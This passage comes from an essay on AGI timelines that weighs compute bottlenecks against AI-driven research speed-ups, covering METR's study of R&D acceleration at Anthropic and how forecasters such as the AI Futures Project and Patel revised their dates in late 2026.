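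By those figures, once AIs did all the research, algorithmic efficiency would grow at about 0.94 times the rate of experiment compute (0.96 × ⅔, divided by 1 − 0.32). Progress in algorithms would then slow whenever growth in chips slowed. Someone who accepted these numbers and expected spending to level off could base a long AGI timeline on compute, even with AI researchers available.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the feedback from AI improving AI is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It finds plausible ways around two major obstacles: fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. For instance, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to repeat an old experiment, though not necessarily to run the next one. In Forethought's *How quick and big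 would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulations with fixed compute suggest that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily exceed three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but won't reach thirty times without a major change of paradigm.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that training time matters more than economic models usually allow. He shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If every generation takes at least a month, growth cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain from each generation. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so Ord's result limits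 the most extreme scenarios more than it limits early AGI.

### How well labour replaces compute

These forecasts all depend on ρ, and for a long time nobody had a good estimate of it. Epoch AI noted this in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses. Epoch AI also noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other, which is some reason to expect the same in AI research.

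In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite results from two versions of the production function. The baseline version, which counts raw experiment compute, gave a σ well above 1, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. The other version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, gave a σ close to zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute.

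The answers differ because the leading models kept growing. If a company's experiment compute and the training compute of a leading model both rise fivefold in a year, the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which of the two versions to use therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Small experiments sometimes can't show whether an idea will work at scale. Google's Vision Transformer beat convolutional networks only after very large training runs, so a team that could run only a small test would have dropped it. The same goes for DeepSeek's most important innovations, if Epoch AI is right that they work best at scale. Other improvements take little compute to test. An engineer who makes a chip produce more tokens per second can measure the gain in minutes, and it usually carries over to a large run.

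People who expect an explosion also object that a strongly negative ρ fits the past badly. Over the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. At ρ = −1, a 100-million-fold rise in compute with a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply output by about 2,000, almost exactly as much as unlimited compute would. Nearly all the extra compute would have been wasted, which is hard to believe given how much the laboratories gained from it. But the objection depends on raw compute being the right measure. If researchers needed ever larger experiments, useful compute grew by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

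Laboratories could settle much of this by randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing their findings, an experiment the Effective Altruism Forum post proposes. Without such experiments, the best evidence comes from companies that already use AI in research.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

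METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

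The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic's scores on some benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

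Much of the acceleration can't be seen from outside. Scores for unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed, but Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

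METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

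Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r or ρ. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central questions, though METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

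### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the evidence. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. The AIs mostly helped people rather than working alone. METR found that the AIs couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

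Training compute was still growing, but no faster than before, so the acceleration in everything else was larger than 1.9×. Suppose training compute had supplied 56% of Anthropic's previous progress, as in the earlier example of 17.5× yearly growth. It would still supply 0.56 of the new total of 1.9, leaving 1.34 for better algorithms and data, which used to supply 0.44. Algorithms and data would then have to be improving about three times as fast as before, or about 1.9 times as fast using METR's lower estimate of 1.4×. Anthropic's split may differ from the industry's, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

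Experiment compute could explain some of that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a version of the production function with ρ near 0, in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

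If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records. This argument is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns the growth of training compute.

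Kwa (2026) used the amount of code merged to address the same question. Kwa works at METR, but this was a personal view and some colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't speed up anything else, the production function with ρ near 0 gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times the research output per person.

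The answer hardly changes if coding and other work complement each other. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so AI must have sped up coding by far more than eightfold for code output to rise eightfold. At σ = 0.5 the required speed-up is 23-fold, and research output still rises 2.75-fold. Kwa's bigger worry is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, or write code that nobody needs. If it writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the gain in output per researcher falls to around twofold.

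Kwa then applies the same formula as Tadepalli, which both take from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research and development by 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.8×, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. There is good reason to discount such reports, because in METR's randomised trial of early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

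Even if the staff are right, with α = 0.5 and compute fixed, a twelvefold increase in labour multiplies research output by 3.5 at ρ near 0, by 3.0 at ρ = −0.2 and by 1.8 at ρ = −1. METR's main estimate requires algorithms and data to improve about three times as fast. This fits ρ = −0.2, at which more labour could still raise output roughly tenfold. Its lower estimate requires about 1.9 times, which fits ρ = −1 and would mean that Anthropic could gain little more from labour without more chips. If the staff exaggerate the increase in labour, higher values of ρ fit better. The evidence is therefore compatible with both an intelligence explosion and an early halt.

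METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against progress stopping soon, although METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study. The finding also covers only one year, while long AGI timelines span ten or more.

The study creates problems for both sides of the argument about long forecasts. It counts against the strong version of the compute argument because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Research therefore has a large effect, and a shortage of good research could delay AGI. A defender of the compute argument could point to Tadepalli's extra experiment compute, but even on that account labour supplies 55% of the gain.

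Research can speed up a great deal within a year, which matters for long forecasts that rest on slow research. In the earlier calculation with Lindy's law, doubling the pace of discovery cut the chance of a ten-year wait for a transformer-sized breakthrough by about a third. METR's figure can't go straight into that calculation, though, because METR measured scores on well-specified tasks, and finding a new way to learn may not be one of them.

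### Naam and Lambert on what faster research can do

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, doubts that AI improving AI will ever cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He points to sharply diminishing returns, since keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources, and thinks better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

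Naam's estimate implies that r times labour's share is roughly 0.1–0.2. A loop that weak still amplifies progress from other sources. If every 1% gain in algorithms brings a further 0.2%, which brings a further 0.04%, and so on, the total is 1.25%. On this estimate, AI would raise the long-run growth rate by perhaps 10–25%, with chips and people still setting the underlying pace. Anthropic's apparent doubling doesn't refute this, because researchers can get a large one-off gain from new tools without the loop sustaining itself. But it makes the estimate look low, and Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration.

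After METR's study appeared, Naam accepted in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had accelerated, though he thinks much of this came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI.

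His main evidence in November was the length of the tasks that models can complete inside AI companies. He reports that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR's time horizons are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than the figures he reports. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

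Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The remaining gap is probably real, since benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, while a researcher's requests often have neither.

AI that is limited to short tasks could still speed up research a lot, because a researcher can hand out dozens of 16-minute jobs at once and check the results. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists people. But the limit makes it less likely that companies can soon remove people from the process. As long as people have to divide up and check the work, their time restricts how much AI labour a company can use. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against full automation within a year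 or so than against faster research now.

Lambert expects more from research done by AI than Naam does, but doubts that it will produce a different kind of model. He thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the parts that choose architectures and data for today's class of models. A computer can measure the results of much of this work, such as how many tokens a chip processes per second or how much each answer costs. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by something like 10–30% after announcing its price, and Lambert expects agents to get close to the hardware's limits.

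In the production function, gains like these act as extra compute. If an experiment needs 30% less compute, the same chips can run 1.4 times as many, which raises the limit on research output by the same factor. This makes Lambert's expectations more favourable to rapid progress than a fixed K suggests. But he thinks companies will make the easy gains in a few years. Designing chips and models together should bring further gains of orders of magnitude, but over a longer period.

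Lambert calls the process "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling", a more modest description than recursive self-improvement. He thinks it would greatly help AI spread through the economy even if models gained no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. But he doubts whether AI will have the ideas that lead to new kinds of models. METR's index can't settle that question because it measures how well models do tasks that people have already specified.

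Companies may not need AI to have those ideas, though. If AI can implement and test ideas quickly, a person with an unusual idea about continual learning could test it in days instead of months, and researchers could try many ideas that nobody previously had time to build. This would help most where a small experiment can show whether an idea works. Researchers would still have to compete for chips to test an idea that shows its value only in a model trained at full scale.

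## How the forecasts have fared

METR's study, published on 5 November 2026, led several forecasters to change their dates within days. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines on 10 November, and on 13 November Patel announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Both had given dates and reasons before, so we can check why their forecasts changed, and the reason was rarely a change in the supply of compute.

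### The AI Futures Project's dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario used the year its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians because they gave a lot of weight to much later dates. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median forecasts for AGI when AI 2027 came out as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the project's shift to later dates look larger than it was.

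The project forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, followed by an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines AGI as this last milestone, which is a stricter definition than most. Dates in the table are medians unless otherwise noted.

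| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 | – | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | – |
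| November 2026 | – | 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April 2025 date for coding is for a "superhuman coder", a similar milestone that the project used at the time.

The later dates of January 2026 came mostly from a new forecasting model rather than from new evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. 一色 (2026), who edits the Japanese site Deep Insider, instead attributed the delay to shortages of power and chips and to slow data-centre construction. The model does allow for compute growth to slow, but the project names the smaller research speedup as the main cause. 一色 seems to have drawn the same inference that the compute argument relies on.

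Lifland's own date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. He wanted to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out.

By April, progress on long tasks had been faster than the project expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. This shrinks the estimated compute gap, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

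In August the dates moved only slightly, but the project had a new way of estimating them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the uplift is U now and an Automated Coder corresponds to U<sub>AC</sub>, and if the part above 1 grows exponentially, then

months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((U<sub>AC</sub> − 1)/(U − 1))

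Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or 21 months, ending in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure, though. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the least it could be, while Anthropic's staff reported 4 in an April survey. Using 1.04 in the formula delays the Automated Coder to spring 2030, and using 4 brings it forward to September 2027. The forecast therefore varies by two and a half years depending on which figure is used, though the study probably understated the uplift and the staff probably overstated it.

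The November forecast was a response to an observed speed-up in research. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's study that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. AI would produce roughly that speed-up if it accounted for 80% of a doubling, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.74. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the observed speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

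When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The project mostly concluded that the model was wrong, though it has not settled why and calls its analysis highly preliminary. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3×, and if AI accounted for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2×. If the overall speed-up were a doubling and AI's share were 44%, which follows from Tadepalli's view that extra experiment compute caused much of the speed-up, AI's contribution would be about 1.4×. Either figure would justify a much smaller change to the forecast date.

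The forecasts moved mainly because of a different view of how AI speeds up research, faster measured progress, and then a research speed-up observed inside a company. Compute growth is an important input to the project's model, but in most of its simulations, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. In January 2026 Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2035. Ten months later he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, and this change did not depend on a new forecast of chip production.

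The AI 2027 scenario has been a little too fast so far. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in. By August the estimate was 70–90%. In November the project calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although that is only one of the quantities it predicted.

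### Patel's change of mind

Patel is the clearest example of someone who made a long forecast for reasons other than compute and then dropped it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in "the next decade or two". He saw continual learning as the obstacle and thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

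He had considered the reply that automated AI researchers would solve continual learning, but found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would find an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. One commenter answered that AI needed only to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning was 5–15 years away at the usual pace, AI that did all the coding and helped interpret experiments might shorten that to one to three years.

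Eleven months later, Patel took much the same view as the commenter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. This is a harder target than the AGI he forecast earlier, so his forecast has changed by more than the difference in dates. He says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

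METR's study was one reason, but progress in mathematics seems to have mattered as much. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand things while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model.

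He borrows an example from Sholto Douglas, who thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because others had already identified its core mechanism, attention, as useful. If many advances are combinations of known parts, AIs that try combinations tirelessly should find them sooner. This is a good reason to expect faster progress of the kind deep learning has already made, but it applies to continual learning only if the parts for that already exist. Alexander's argument about new paradigms has the same weakness.

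Patel's opinion of existing models has changed much less. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still considers them worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects better AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Cindy Wu objected that turning a vague ability into a score that AI can't cheat is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered that good general scores exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on one task also tend to help with others, as the transformer did after researchers invented it to beat existing systems at translation.

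Patel's long and short forecasts both depended on whether AI could do the research that would remove the obstacle. In December 2025 he thought it couldn't, and by November 2026 he thought it soon could. Compute wasn't his reason for making the long forecast or for giving it up.

### Other forecasters with reasons besides compute

In 2021 Lifland's median forecast was around 2060, which he attributes to a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety are biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of competition mathematics and general knowledge. By the start of 2024 his median was 2038. In August 2026 he still gave a 10% chance that no Automated Coder would exist before October 2070.

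Erdil has moved less than Patel. His median for automating all remote work was about 2045 in April 2025, and his median for full automation was 2040 in November 2026. The wait he expects has shrunk from about 20 years to under 14. If "full automation" includes physical work, he has moved further than the dates suggest. He told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is. He gives one a 10–20% chance in the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. His published case in 2025 relied mostly on revenue, but his main doubt in this exchange is how far research can go without more chips and data, which is closer to the compute argument.

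Yann LeCun thinks language models that write one token after another can't reach human level, because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. Yet Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. So someone can believe the present approach won't reach human level without forecasting a very late date.

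In December 2025, Karpathy reversed his view of coding agents, which had been one of his reasons for expecting AGI to take a decade, but we can't infer from this what date he would now give. Sutton's doubts about language models concern which method will win in the end, so quick gains by those models don't resolve them. Naam remained sceptical even after METR's study.

Mowshowitz thinks the November updates were in the right direction but overdue. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He also worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a serious possibility.

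### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

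| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
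| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most, but still not nearly optimistic enough. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

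The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

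Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would settle halfway between the old trend and the new one, but it stayed on the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. When a benchmark is new, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates the pattern a little, because it finds underestimates first. A forecast that AI will reach 32% by the end of December can turn out too low in September, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may well prove too optimistic, for example, but nobody could have shown that in October. Early scoring can't explain a benchmark score three times the forecast with months to spare,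 or the early misses on questions that closed at the end of 2025.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, concedes that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. This record gives some support to people whose long forecasts rest on slow diffusion. However, many forecasters with early AGI dates also expected no large economic effects by now, so the record does little to separate the two groups.

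### The record of compute-based forecasts

Sarma and colleagues review the main ways of forecasting AGI. They see merit in compute-based models, which start from measurable quantities such as chips, arithmetic operations and dollars. Forecasters who use them must also state assumptions that others can check, and scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, have held over several orders of magnitude.

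Their criticisms are about the step from compute to AGI. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the estimate can move the forecast by decades. The forecasts only assume that an AI with as much compute as a brain would be generally intelligent. Algorithmic progress may matter more than hardware but is hard to predict, particularly when companies keep their methods secret. Cotra's largest error was in this part of her forecast. As of early 2026, nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

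The AI Futures Project considers the record of this method surprisingly good. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's computing power to forecast AGI in the late 2020s, when few others would have predicted it so early. But Hans Moravec, who helped pioneer the method, wrongly predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look good only if AGI arrives in the next few years, so they can't yet be evidence that it will.

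Other forecasting methods also have problems. The median forecast in one large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Prediction platforms have a good record on short-term questions, but that may not carry over to an unprecedented one. In one tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The big technology companies' heavy investment is also a kind of forecast, but those companies make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent confirmation.

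The forecasts from all these methods have moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues take as a sign that the shift is real. This would be stronger evidence if the forecasters worked independently. Kokotajlo set his doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped Patel with his November essay. Patel and the project then both relied on the same METR study, so their agreement in November is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

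### When a long forecast can fail

No AGI forecast made in recent years has come true, and the short-timeline forecasts will be the first to fail. In March 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* predicts that this forecast will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled by October 2026 suggests that this sceptical forecast was too slow, because engineering is only one part of progress.

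A long forecast made in 2025 is that AGI won't arrive before 2035. Only AGI's arrival before 2035 could prove it wrong, and it can't come true until then. Until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can fail are short ones, and they will keep failing as their dates pass. A list of failed predictions of early AGI would look much the same in 2026 whether AGI were three or thirty years away.

Benchmark results give earlier evidence, but only about some long forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster benchmark gains. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability can expect both rapid benchmark gains and late AGI. According to Epoch AI, this view of benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

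A made-up example shows how much the record should move someone who is unsure. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that AGI comes early, a 35% chance that it comes late because progress is slow, and a 35% chance that it comes late because benchmarks mislead. Suppose also that gains as fast as those of 2025–2026 had a 50% chance of occurring in the first and third cases, but only a 5% chance in the second. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of the gains in that case, and rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives about 44% for the first case, 5% for the second and 51% for the third.

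| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early | 30% | 44% |
| AGI comes late because progress is slow | 35% | 5% |
| AGI comes late because benchmarks mislead | 35% | 51% |

The probability of late AGI falls from 70% to 56%, and almost all of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that benchmarks are misleading. METR's study does little to test that possibility because it also relied on benchmarks. AI doing work that nobody has specified in advance, or learning on the job as a new employee does, would be better evidence.

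The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher can be checked at the end of 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. If none has appeared, forecasters who gave it more than a 50% chance will have to revise their dates substantially. Forecasters with long timelines will learn much less. In 2025 Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. If he spread that chance evenly over the ten years, he would expect only about an 8% chance of it by the end of 2027. If it hadn't happened by then, his probability that it would take more than ten years would rise from 70% to about 76%.
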